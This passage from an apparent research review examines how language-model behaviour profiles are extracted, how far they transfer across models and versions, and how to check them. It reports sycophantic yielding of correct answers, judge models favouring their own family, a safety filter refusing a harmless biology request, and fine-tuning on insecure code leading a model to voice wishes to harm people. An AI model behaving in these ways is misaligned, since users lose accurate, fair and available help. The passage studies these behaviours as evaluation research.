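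In one of the study's sample conversations, a user asks for shorter product titles for a shopping website. Under the main instructions, Claude labelled the assistant's values as helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence. Claude answered "none" under a second set of instructions, which asked only for values the assistant stated explicitly and told Claude to disregard ordinary assistant conduct.

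The study's human annotators also had trouble separating the help that any assistant gives from help that went beyond it. The researchers kept the ordinary kind because leaving it out would give an incomplete picture of what Claude does. That is reasonable for describing Claude alone, but it means the most common labels would probably fit most assistants. Helpfulness came first, in 23.4% of conversations, followed by professionalism in 22.9%.

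### Gaps filled from a general picture

Language models are trained on a lot of text about AI assistants, and an extractor with little evidence may rely on that knowledge instead. Pei and colleagues' untested remark about GPT-5 under social pressure looks like an example. It is only one sentence, though, and no study covered here has counted such sentences across profiles, so it is unclear how often extractors do this.

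An extractor is less likely to fill gaps if it has to cite evidence for every claim. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) built a procedure with this requirement for a different purpose. Their source models solved logic puzzles and wrote out their reasoning, and an extractor turned the reasoning into a network of claims, such as that a certain cell contains a tent. Each claim included a reference to the sentence it came from. A model then checked the claims against the surrounding text and discarded those without support. Where the reasoning skipped a step, the procedure inserted a placeholder to mark the gap.

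The researchers checked 200 of the extracted links between claims by hand and found 151 (75.5%) fully correct. The extractor worked under tight rules, and most of its errors were missing premises rather than invented connections. Omission is the safer error in a behavioural profile. But an extractor describing a model's character has far more freedom to invent than one working on a puzzle, where the number of possible claims is limited.

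### The vocabulary

Another sample from Huang and colleagues shows how word choice can turn an observation into praise. It comes from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, so here Claude was reading another developer's model. The user wanted proof that Islamic law forbids currency trading. The assistant set out both scholarly positions and advised the user to ask a qualified scholar. When the user insisted, it said it could not offer personal opinions.

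Claude labelled the assistant's values as epistemic humility, religious respect, neutrality and deference to expertise. A less sympathetic reader might have written "evasiveness". Both descriptions fit the transcript, but a predictor given "epistemic humility" would expect the model to admit uncertainty about its own answers, while one given "evasiveness" would expect it to avoid other controversial questions.

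The instructions probably encouraged the kinder wording, because they asked for values and few people would call evasiveness a value. They also told Claude to look first for places where the assistant endorsed the user's values and helped to achieve them, which may partly explain why helpfulness tops the list. Claude still applied the unflattering labels "dominance" and "amorality" to a very small share of conversations, and labels like these led the researchers to possible jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training.

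In a separate task, Claude had to classify how the assistant responded to the user's values. Under the instructions, "strong resistance" includes any case where the assistant refuses a request or declines to answer. In the conversation about currency trading, the assistant declined to write what the user asked for, but Claude chose "neutral acknowledgment". If the instructions are read literally, "strong resistance" seems to fit better.

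These examples show that wording can shape an extracted description. Claude did all the extracting, so the examples don't show that the effect depends on which model does it. The label "religious devotion" may describe a prayer that Claude wrote at a user's request, but the annotators found it debatable whether such a value belongs to Claude.

### What 98.8% agreement means

Huang and colleagues report that six annotators reviewed 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback and agreed with Claude's value labels 98.8% of the time, which corresponds to 79 of the 80 conversations. With this sample size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 93% to almost 100%. Agreement on the type of response was lower, at 90%.

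The annotators reviewed Claude's labels rather than labelling the conversations independently. They were told to think of values they would have chosen, then check whether Claude's labels covered them and whether its written reasoning inferred too much or too little. Their agreement shows that Claude's labels usually seemed reasonable to someone who had read the conversation. It doesn't show that people would have chosen the same labels without seeing Claude's, since a label like "epistemic humility" is easier to accept than to think of. The researchers also did not test whether the annotators agreed with one another, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

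The figure is even less informative about how often Claude expresses a value. Suppose Claude tags "helpfulness" whenever it could plausibly apply, while another extractor does so only when the assistant makes an unusual effort. An annotator who checks one conversation at a time might approve nearly all of both extractors' decisions. Yet one extractor could report helpfulness in 40% of conversations and the other in 10%, so at least one of them would produce a wrong axiom about the rate.

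The figure also doesn't show whether Claude judges its own model family too favourably. About 91% of the conversations came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model that did the labelling. The researchers warn that Claude may be predisposed to find helpful behaviour because its training emphasised helpfulness. They add that the same training may help it understand the principles behind Claude's answers. Both are plausible, and a study with only one extractor can't show which is right.

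### The follow-up with a fixed list

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* replaced the open-ended labels with a fixed list. The researchers merged the 3,307 labels into 339 broader values, and Claude marked each one as present or absent in 309,815 conversations. They sampled equally from Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and from 20 languages.

A checklist makes it harder for the extractor to skip behaviour it treats as ordinary, because it has to consider every item. But the list comes from labels that Claude gave to older Claude models, so it may have no items for habits that Claude missed then.

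The researchers reduced the 339 values to four scales, one of which runs from deference to caution. Opus 4.7 leaned towards caution by 0.24 standard deviations and Sonnet 4.6 towards deference by 0.14. This gap of 0.38 is small. If positions on the scale follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation only about 61% of the time.

A labelling habit that affects all three models equally cancels out when the researchers compare them. If Claude marks caution too readily everywhere, Opus 4.7 still scores higher on caution than Sonnet 4.6 by the right amount. A habit that varies across models or languages does not cancel out. The study reports more warmth in Arabic and more rigour in English, but Claude could produce the same pattern by interpreting polite phrases differently in the two languages.

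Anthropic compared the results with impressions from outside the labelling process. Some users had remarked that Opus 4.7 hedges more than other models, and staff had described it as relatively transparent and humble. These impressions support the ranking of the models but offer little support for the size of the differences. They were also informal, and some came from the company that trained the models.

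### Names, and favour towards the family

An extractor that knows the target's name may write what it has read about that model instead of what the transcripts show, though this is still a conjecture. In *Strangers to Themselves*, an outside analyst given only the name formed a plausible but mostly generic picture, which suggests that the main danger is a generic profile presented as specific to the target. Giving an extractor the same transcripts with the right name, a wrong name and no name would test the conjecture.

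Leaving out the name may not be enough. The instructions for labelling values in *Values in the Wild* mention only "the AI assistant", but the researchers note that Claude's conversations are often recognisable anyway. (The earlier instructions, which selected subjective conversations, do name Claude.)

A model's ability to recognise its own texts seems to be linked to favouritism towards them. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that a model scoring texts could give its own higher scores than others that people considered equally good. GPT-4 and Llama 2 could also tell their own texts from others' with some success, without special training. When the researchers fine-tuned models to change this ability, the models that recognised their own texts better also favoured them more.

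Language models have been shown to favour their own answers when judging, an effect called self-preference, although a higher score for a judge's own family can be correct if its answers are better. An extractor with the same tendency might call its own long answers "thorough" and another model's "long-winded", but this is conjecture. *Strangers to Themselves* found that models gave more flattering forecasts when a question was about "you", but an extractor reading anonymous transcripts does not receive that cue.

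### The crossed design

Researchers can separate favouritism from real differences by having every extractor profile every target. Each extractor reads the same transcripts, with names removed, and follows the same instructions. A fixed procedure then turns each profile into a score, such as a rating of the target's caution from 0 to 10.

The scores in this invented example show how it works.

| Extractor | Target A | Target B | Target C |
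|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The three cells in which a model profiles itself average 6.67, and the other six average 4.67. The own-model effect is therefore 2 points.

Half of extractor A's apparent favouritism towards its own model is a general tendency to score models as more cautious. Extractor A gives target A a 9 and the other extractors give it a 5, a difference of 4 points. But extractor A also scores target C 2 points higher than extractor B does, and target B 2 points higher than extractor C does.

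The scores for target C, by contrast, hide the effect. Extractor C gives its own model 5, the same as extractor A does, but extractor B, which is as strict as C, gives it only 3. Once the general tendencies are removed, each extractor scores its own model 2 points above the pattern in the other cells.

Comparing the averages works because the score for extractor *e* and target *t* can be split into parts:

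$$s_{et} = \mu + g_e + c_t + \delta\,[e=t] + \varepsilon_{et}$$

Here μ is the overall level, *g* is the extractor's general tendency to give high or low scores, *c* is how cautious the target appears to extractors in general, and ε is noise. The bracket equals 1 when a model profiles itself and 0 otherwise, so δ is the own-model effect. Each extractor and each target appears in one of the three own-model cells and two of the six others. Each *g* and *c* therefore has a weight of one third in both averages, so subtracting one average from the other cancels them.

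Most existing studies fill only part of such a grid. Pei and colleagues used a single evaluator, which also profiled itself, so their study fills one row. If the evaluator gives itself a high score, nobody can tell from that row whether the score is accurate. Huang and colleagues fill only cells in which Claude analyses Claude.

A full grid needs several profiles in each cell, since a single profile can't show how much the results vary by chance. It should also treat models from the same developer, such as GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, as related rather than independent. The own-model effect may arise because extractors inflate their own models' caution by 2 points, or because they detect caution that other extractors miss. Replacing the caution scores with each profile's error against measured behaviour would separate these explanations. Errors in the own-model cells should be larger if the extractors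 are inflating caution and smaller if they are detecting it more accurately.

### Six extractors on the same reasoning

Berdoz and colleagues come closest to this design. They had six extractors turn the same puzzle reasoning from three source models into networks of claims. They then calculated an efficiency score for each network. The score is higher when the reasoning concentrates on the steps that lead to the solution. The table gives the average of three runs.

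| Extractor | Kimi's reasoning | DeepSeek's reasoning | Qwen3's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Kimi | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.29 |

All six extractors, including DeepSeek itself, gave DeepSeek's reasoning the lowest score. The researchers conclude that no extractor systematically inflates the scores of its own family. This is the best evidence that a conclusion about a model can hold when the extractor changes, although for GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS the gap is only 0.01, far smaller than the variation between runs.

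The lower three rows form a complete grid, so the calculation from the invented example applies. The own-model cells average 0.207 and the others 0.172, an effect of 0.035. Nearly all of this effect comes from Qwen3, which scored its own reasoning at 0.29, while the other five extractors scored it between 0.15 and 0.22. Without Qwen3, the effect shrinks to 0.005. Scores in these cells typically varied by about 0.05 between runs, so Qwen3's result could be due to chance. It is still a reason to repeat the test with more runs before ruling out an own-model effect.

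The extractors also agreed less on how high the scores were than on their order. Berdoz and colleagues report that efficiency varies by 1.9% across extractors. In their published table, however, the extractors' averages run from about 0.15 to 0.22, a variation of roughly 12%, so they may have calculated the 1.9% differently.

The same extractor sometimes produced different claims when the researchers reran it on the same text. The average overlap between two runs, measured as the number of claims found in both divided by the number found in either, ranged from 0.65 to 0.98, depending on the extractor and the source.

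The task gave the extractors little room for favouritism because they chose from a fixed set of claim types, and the score came from the shape of the network, which involves no praise or blame. An extractor that decides whether a model is "humble" or "evasive" has much more room to favour models related to it, but nobody appears to have published a crossed test of free-form profiles.

### A judge with the same bias

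A judge can miss an extractor's error if the judge makes the same error. In the ratings that Contreras collected, judge models agreed with the models' self-descriptions more than people did, which suggests this could happen. It is still a conjecture for extracted axioms, but two studies show what happens to scores when the judge changes.

*SpecEval* used GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge whether answers followed the developers' rules. When each model judged its own answers against its developer's rules, Anthropic's model scored 0.816, OpenAI's 0.759 and Google's 0.64. The averages over all three judges were not very different, which counts against strong self-preference. But this comparison understates any self-preference, because the model being judged is also one of the three judges averaged. If it scored its own answers 0.06 higher than the other two judges did,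 its score would be only 0.04 above the average.

In one example, all three judges decided that Claude and Gemini had broken an OpenAI rule about short, non-judgemental refusals and that GPT-4.1 had followed it. The Claude and Gemini judges therefore marked down their own models' answers. A rule this specific leaves little room for taste, so it may reduce self-preference. Specific axioms may also reduce it more than vague ones do.

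Staab and colleagues used GPT-5-mini as their judge, then had Claude Sonnet 4 rate all the answers to the sex questions again. GPT-5-mini found slightly less bias than Claude did, which the researchers take as a sign that it does not overestimate bias, including in GPT-5's answers. But a judge that favoured its own family would underestimate bias in GPT-5, so the relevant test is whether GPT-5-mini was more lenient towards GPT-5 than towards other models. It is some reassurance that GPT-5-mini found less bias in Claude Sonnet 4 than in GPT-5 on race (1.47 against 1.66) and religion (1.43 against 1.48).

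### When everyone agrees and is wrong

The crossed design reveals only errors that differ between extractors. If all of them overstate caution by 3 points, the error becomes part of the overall level μ and the own-model effect stays the same. The design also does not reveal errors that vary from target to target but are common to all extractors. For example, all the extractors might mistake long answers with many qualifications for caution, even when the target goes on to help with a dangerous request.

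Let *T* be a target's true caution, *S* the error that all extractors share about that target, and *E* the error of one extractor. If the three are independent, the correlations across targets are

$$r_{\text{between extractors}} = \frac{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_S^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_S^2+\sigma_E^2} \qquad\qquad r_{\text{with the truth}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_S^2+\sigma_E^2}}$$

where each σ² is the variance of that part. Suppose the variances are 1 for the truth, 3 for the shared error and 1 for the individual error. Two extractors then agree with a correlation of 0.80, but each has a correlation of only 0.45 with the truth. Averaging more extractors removes only the individual errors, so even an unlimited number of them would reach just 0.50.

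While developing their test, Staab and colleagues found that judge models tended to confuse mentioning a bias with expressing it, so an answer that described a stereotype in order to reject it could count as biased. They had to add a separate score for acknowledging a bias. An extractor that made the same mistake would write that a model "expresses stereotypes", and a judge that also made it would mark the axiom as accurate.

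In *SpecEval*, most models scored badly on an OpenAI rule that tells the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice and disclaim expertise. When the researchers read the judges' explanations, they found that models had lost marks for explaining how to perform CPR in an emergency. They blame the wording of the rule and the judges' narrow reading of it. Anyone who saw only the scores would conclude that most models do little to prevent imminent harm, although these answers were attempts to prevent it.

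## Do axioms drawn from one model hold for another model or a later version?

A profile can pass every check on its source model and still be wrong about the next release or another company's model. Suppose model A gives up a correct answer in 20% of the conversations where a user objects, and model B does so in 80%. The axiom "Gives up a correct answer when the user objects" is true of both if it means only that they sometimes do this. A reader given the axiom and unlabelled transcripts from each model couldn't tell which model it came from, although ten conversations with each would nearly always show which one gives up correct answers more often. A predictor that took the axiom literally and always forecast that the model would give up its answer would be right 20% of the time about A and 80% of the time about B.

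An axiom may seem to hold for every model only because it is vague. Adding a rate makes it more useful but ties it to one model. "Gives up one correct answer in five" describes model A exactly, but model B gives up four in five. Naming a condition has the same effect. If A yields mainly to users who claim expertise and B mainly to users who repeat themselves, an axiom that names either condition fits only one of them.

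### Why an axiom might carry over

Developers train their models on overlapping text and then use similar methods to refine them, so their models may behave alike. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a more specific reason in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that a model first learns to imitate the many people and fictional characters in its training text, and that later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant. If developers build that character from similar material, their models may share traits that nobody chose. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refers to "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar, and OpenAI's o3 sometimes claims to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. The axiom "Sometimes describes itself as if it were human" would fit both models. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and do not test extracted axioms.

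Some shared habits are oddly specific. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026), 27 of 44 models asked to pick a word answered "serendipity" at least once in four tries. An extractor that had read outputs from only one of those 27 models might well have assumed the habit was unique to that model.

The models also share some internal structure. In *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, Kim and Han (2026) compared five open models on ten contrasts, including refusal and sycophancy. For each contrast, they subtracted a model's average internal activity on one set of prompts from its average on the opposite set, which gives a direction in the model's internal space. Different models' spaces are not directly comparable, so Kim and Han described each direction by its similarity to the activity that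 300 fixed reference prompts produce in the same model.

Directions for the same contrast then had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, where 1 would mean identical directions. Between Gemma and those four, the average was 0.19. The 0.79 is probably a little high, because Kim and Han chose the layer of each model that maximised this similarity. These directions show how a model represents a behaviour, but not how often it behaves that way. A and B could represent giving way to a user identically, yet A might do it 20% of the time and B 80%.

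How well an axiom carries over probably depends on the behaviour, since *Strangers to Themselves* found a far lower model-specific share for exam performance than for breaking an airline's rules.

### Where models part company

Models differ most visibly when a request sets two reasonable values against each other. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, had three models write over 300,000 such requests. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve models answered each request, and Claude 4 Opus scored every answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it), once for each of the two values. The disagreement on request *x* is the larger of the two standard deviations:

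$$D(x) = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \mathrm{SD}\big(r_1^{v}, \dots, r_{12}^{v}\big)$$

At least one pair of the twelve models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000. These counts are weak evidence of how often models disagree in everyday use, because the researchers designed the requests to force a choice between values and rewrote many of them to push harder towards one side. But they do show that an axiom drawn from one model is most likely to fail for another when a request forces such a choice. For example, "Follows the user's formatting instructions" might hold for all twelve models on most requests but fail for some when the instruction is to leave out a warning.

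Some priorities differed by developer. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, OpenAI's models efficiency, and Gemini 2.5 Pro emotional depth. The study included only one model each from Google and xAI, so it can't separate differences between developers from differences between models in those two cases. Claude 4 Opus also named the values, so the Claude results carry the risks of Claude describing Claude. Other values, such as business effectiveness, showed no clear pattern by developer, but some models expressed them 4.5 times as often as others.

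A shared developer and generation are not enough to justify reusing axioms either. After removing near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues had 9,245 requests on which Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet disagreed strongly, and 21,953 on which o3 and o4-mini did. In one case, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would not write a letter in the voice of a user's dead father. In another, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus would not simply hand over code for a homework assignment. The other nine models responded differently in each case, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet was in both groups.

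Part of the difference between the two Claude 4 models comes from a separate safety filter for biological risks that Anthropic deployed with Opus. The filter blocked even a harmless request for a study plan in synthetic biology. The axiom "Refuses questions about biology" may therefore be accurate for Opus with the filter but wrong for Opus without it.

Parikh reports that whether a model holds its position under pressure varies with its generation, while how it does so varies with its developer. If this pattern is general, an axiom about whether GPT-5 gives way would transfer best to other companies' models of the same age, and an axiom about how it stands firm would transfer best to other OpenAI models.

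### Classifiers trained on one model's games

The clearest failure of transfer involves trained classifiers rather than written axioms. In a later revision of *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (first released in 2025), Starace and Soule had Llama 3.1 8B play a text-based dungeon game in 36 roles. Each role combined one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) with one of the nine moral outlooks that Dungeons & Dragons calls "alignments", such as lawful good or chaotic evil. They trained one classifier to identify the motivation from the record of a game and another to identify the moral outlook.

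The researchers then froze both classifiers and applied them to games in which three other models played the same roles. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time for outlook and 25% for motivation. The last two columns give the shares of safety-seeking and wealth-seeking players that the classifier recognised.

| Model playing the game | Outlook correct | Motivation correct | Safety-seekers recognised | Wealth-seekers recognised |
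|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (source) | 34.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.4% | 59% | 21% | 98% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.5% | 60% | 6% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.4% | 64% | 6% | 100% |

Starace and Soule describe accuracy on outlook as falling to chance. This is true of Llama 3.3 70B, where the classifier labelled 99% of the games lawful good. Accuracy for Qwen and Mistral is poor but above chance by more than the sampling error, which is only around one percentage point with about 1,000 games each. The perfect scores for wealth-seekers may overstate the classifier's ability, because a classifier that answers "wealth" whenever it is unsure would recognise nearly all of them.

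The classifiers failed most on Llama 3.3 70B, which is from the same family as the source model, Llama 3.1 8B. Players had to ask a question before each move, and the classifiers read those questions. Llama 3.1 8B's questions averaged 14 words and Llama 3.3 70B's averaged 40. A judge model rated the larger model's role-play as coherent and faithful as the others', though from only 12 examples per model. A technical fault is unlikely, because the motivation classifier was right every time on new games by Llama 3.1 8B that went through the same procedure. The classifiers had apparently learned how Llama 3.1 8B words its questions when it plays a safety-seeker.

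A written axiom such as "takes armour before gold" does not depend on the length of a question, so it might transfer to a new model better than a classifier does, though nobody has tested this. Retraining the classifiers for each new model might have restored their accuracy, but the researchers did not do so. A judge could also become less accurate on a new model. One checked only on Claude's transcripts might misread hesitation in Grok's, and its verdicts would show no sign of the error.

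### When the fit comes from the target's own data

An old profile can appear to transfer because someone has adjusted it to the new model. The persona experiments by Zhou and colleagues separate the two contributions, using numerical effects in open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They wrote *x* for the effect of a persona attribute on a model's answers before further training, and predicted the effect afterwards as

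$$\hat{y} = g_{ab}\, x$$

where the multiplier *g* can differ by attribute *a* and type of question *b*. The test again sets a pattern borrowed from another model against a single multiplier for everything.

OLMo-3 had the most distinctive pattern. Its own multipliers accounted for 3.1 percentage points more of the squared effects than the single multiplier did, while patterns borrowed from the other six models accounted for 1.8 points less than the single multiplier on average. When the researchers allowed a second adjustment to the target, the borrowed patterns accounted for 0.19 points more on average, but none was significantly better than the single multiplier. The adjusted patterns were not useful even between Tülu and Llama 3.1, which share a base model.

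Written profiles can have the same problem. If someone corrects the rates in a profile of GPT-5 using Grok 4's outputs and finds that the profile now fits Grok 4, the corrections alone may explain the fit. Correcting a generic profile with the same outputs would show whether GPT-5's profile had contributed anything.

Checking whether two patterns look alike is a poor substitute for that test. When Zhou and colleagues reworded the prompts, the old and new multipliers correlated at 0.97 to 0.99, which looks like near-perfect transfer. After they removed the patterns' shared average, the correlation fell to between 0.15 and 0.63. Two profiles can likewise look almost identical because both mostly describe what assistants generally do.

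Some information did carry over. Predicting one model's persona effects directly from another's accounted for a median of 47% of them. When a prompt changed, the old pattern was most useful while new data were scarce. With eight questions per attribute, an adjusted old pattern usually beat an updated one, but with 64 the updated pattern won in all 12 comparisons. An old profile is therefore a reasonable first guess about a new target until more evidence is available to replace it.

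### From one generation to the next

Rudnicka and Juzek (2026), in *Beyond "AI Language"*, measured how writing style changes between generations of models. They took essays that six models had written for a 2024 dataset and gave the same prompts to six more recent models. In the essays on health misinformation, the main dimension along which the use of common words varied accounted for 37.6% of the variation and separated the generations better than it separated the developers. All six models from the 2024 set fell on one side and five of the six newer ones on the other. The exception, Mistral Nemo, dates from mid-2024, so it fits the pattern by age.

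Individual habits changed even more sharply. The older Claude Haiku used about 2,550 contractions per million words, Haiku 4.5 used about 30,600, and GPT-4o used about 1,090. A description of the older Haiku's use of contractions would therefore fit GPT-4o far better than Haiku 4.5. Chance variation between runs cannot explain the twelvefold increase between Haiku versions, since repeat runs of an unchanged Mistral model differed from the original by only about a quarter.

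The use of safety disclaimers also changed in opposite directions across developers. Haiku 4.5 opened 46% of its essays with one, a higher rate than earlier Claude models, while the rate in the GPT line fell to 0.2% with GPT-5.4 Mini. Rudnicka and Juzek measured style, and a model could drop its disclaimers without becoming more willing to help with a dangerous request.

Behavioural tests also show large changes between versions. *The Moving Target* (2026) compared open chat models' scores on trustworthiness benchmarks across 40 generation changes. Scores moved by 8 percentage points on average, compared with an estimated chance variation of about 2.2. Nearly half of the changes were for the worse, so a fault recorded in an old profile may not have shrunk in the newer version.

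### The same name, a different target

A model can change without getting a new name. According to a review in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same model name, which the provider could redirect to an updated version. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test.

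Using a dated version of a model is safer but doesn't guarantee that the axioms will still hold. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared a fixed version of a model in June and August. When set to low reasoning, the model reasoned before answering in 59% of the June runs and none of the August runs. It had also begun to refuse two veterinary questions. One component of the bias under study had halved while a related one was unchanged, so checking a single axiom could easily have missed the change.

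Some reports of silent changes are weaker because the results have other plausible explanations. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a date-stamped version of GPT-4o to evaluate an agent that adapts to its evaluator. It found a strong effect in May 2026, but in June the effect was exactly zero in all eight runs. The study attributes this to a silent update and reports checking the procedure and the model name, but identical zeros could also come from a fault in the test. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suspects a change in infrastructure, but ordinary random variation between outputs would explain the failure just as well.

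Most models are steadier than these cases might suggest. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) collected chatbots' ratings of the same political actions over 25 days. By the end, the ratings from Gemini, Claude Sonnet and two settings of Claude Opus had moved by 0.46 to 0.62 points on average, while they differed from other models' same-day ratings by 0.67 to 0.88. A month-old profile of the right model would usually be a better guide than a fresh profile of a different one. The exception was Mistral, whose ratings moved by about 1.0, mostly after a single mid-month change to its system.

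### Reasoning, system prompts and fine-tuning

The June and August comparison also shows why a profile should record whether the model actually reasoned, as well as the requested setting. A model that reasons after an objection might check its arithmetic and keep its answer, or it might find reasons to adopt the user's view, so an axiom drawn from one mode is only a conjecture about the other.

The software around a model can matter as much as the model. Parikh gave coding agents instructions that contradicted their project's documentation. Some agents never followed the instructions without mentioning the conflict, and others always did. The same model could also behave differently in a different harness (the program that gives an agent its tools and instructions). The axiom "Points out conflicts with the documentation" therefore describes a model in a particular harness.

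The effect of one line in a system prompt also depends on the lines around it. Zhou and colleagues found that in base models, which have had no assistant training, a statement of a persona's trait kept only 2% to 10% of its effect when placed inside a full description of a person. An axiom about how a model responds to a short instruction may fail when that instruction is one of fifty in a prompt.

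Fine-tuning is the change whose effects are hardest to contain. Marks and colleagues discuss experiments in which training a model to write insecure code also led it to express a wish to harm people. They explain that the examples imply a malicious character, since someone who secretly plants security flaws is more likely to be malicious in general. The same examples did not have this broad effect when the training prompts openly asked for insecure code. In another experiment, a model trained on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German did so when told to be Pangolin, although it had seen no examples of such answers. The topic of the training data is therefore not enough to tell which axioms still hold. The axiom about abandoning "Jupiter", for example, needs to be tested again after fine-tuning on code.

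### When a profile needs testing again

Evaluators should retest the whole profile whenever a model's weights change, whether through a new release or fine-tuning. If the system prompt, harness, safety filter or reasoning setting changes, they should test again in the configuration people will use. They should start with axioms about rates and about conflicts between values, because models differ most on these.

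Repeating a small fixed set of prompts every few weeks would catch the larger unannounced changes in a model's behaviour. The set should cover several unrelated behaviours, and each profile should record the dates of its transcripts and the exact settings. No good evidence yet supports a particular interval, but the reported changes to models that kept the same name all appeared within about two months, and Mistral's within 25 days, so an annual check would be too slow for a hosted model.

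## How should a profile be checked against the target's actual outputs?

A check compares the profile with outputs that the extractor never read. No published study appears to have run a full check of this kind on extracted axioms, but researchers have tried the individual steps on self-reports, preferences and numerical forecasts. In order, the evaluator (whoever runs the check) should:

1. rewrite each axiom as a forecast with a scope and a rate;
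2. fix the held-out prompts and the pass marks before looking at any answers;
3. sample the target repeatedly, with any answer options in both orders;
4. have a predictor forecast the answers from the profile without seeing them;
5. have a judge from another model family, checked against human labels, score the outputs without seeing the profile;
6. compare the forecasts with those from several controls;
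7. search for counterexamples;
8. report each axiom as kept, narrowed or dropped.

### Turning an axiom into a forecast

The axiom "Gives up a correct answer when the user objects" doesn't specify the kind of answer, the kind of objection or how often this happens. A testable version would be "When the target has correctly answered a factual question and the user objects once without giving a reason, the target's next message settles on a different answer in 30% to 50% of conversations." The reply "You may be right, it could be Saturn" would not count as giving up the answer, because the target has not settled on Saturn.

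The range has to come from the transcripts the extractor read. If the evaluator adds it after seeing the held-out answers, the range will fit those answers whatever they are.

Some evidence suggests that narrow statements predict behaviour better than broad ones. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models two kinds of questionnaire about themselves, one on broad personality traits and the other on a specific behaviour, such as how carefully the model intended to turn over cards in a risky game. When the questionnaire and the task came in the same conversation, answers about the specific behaviour correlated with conduct at 0.22 for risk-taking, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.67 for honesty. The best correlations for trait scores were only 0.06 to 0.07.

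These were self-reports, and the models could still see their answers when they acted, which may have helped the specific questions more. In separate conversations, the link between self-reports and behaviour collapsed for sycophancy. How a model behaved after a questionnaire about going along with others also poorly predicted how it behaved without one. Each test should therefore start a new conversation that contains neither the axiom nor any earlier test.

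### Prompts and pass marks come first

An evaluator who sets the pass mark after seeing the results can nearly always find one that the profile passes. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute avoided this in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* by announcing their thresholds in advance. They tested whether five unnamed frontier models work harder when success benefits a cause the models prefer. An effect in two models would count as weak evidence of a general pattern, three as moderate and four or more as strong. Two models showed the effect, so the evidence counted as weak.

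The held-out prompts should differ from the extraction prompts in more than wording. If the extractor has read objections to "Jupiter" as the largest planet, a held-out question about the planet with the greatest mass hardly tests anything new. Holding out whole topics is safer. *Strangers to Themselves* went further and kept its agentic misalignment scenarios out of tuning altogether.

Some prompts should also fall just outside the axiom's scope, such as a neutral follow-up in place of the objection.

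There are no accepted pass marks for axioms. A reasonable set for the running example would require the measured rate to fall between 30% and 50% and the forecasts to beat those from a generic profile by a stated margin.

### How many outputs are enough?

To estimate a rate *p* to within a margin *d* with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

independent samples. The requirement is greatest when *p* is 0.5. In that case, a margin of 10 percentage points takes about 96 samples, and a margin of 5 points about 385. An axiom of the form "never" needs a different calculation. If the behaviour appears in none of *n* independent samples, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*, so 100 clean conversations are still compatible with a rate of almost 3%.

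The difficult condition is that the outputs be independent. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman et al., 2026) asked 25 models for advice in 2,262 everyday dilemmas and sampled each answer 20 times. Even where people split evenly between the two possible actions, a model typically recommended the same one more than 90% of the time. Twenty answers to one dilemma therefore show how a model responds to that dilemma but give little evidence of how it responds to others.

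The loss can be calculated. If each prompt gets *m* answers, and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt, *n* answers are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Suppose a target gives way nine times out of ten on half of the prompts and one time out of ten on the other half. Then ρ is 0.64, and 20 prompts with 20 answers each, 400 in all, are worth about 30. Four hundred different prompts with one answer each would be worth the full 400. A few answers per prompt are still useful, because they show how much the target varies, but the rest of the budget should go on new prompts.

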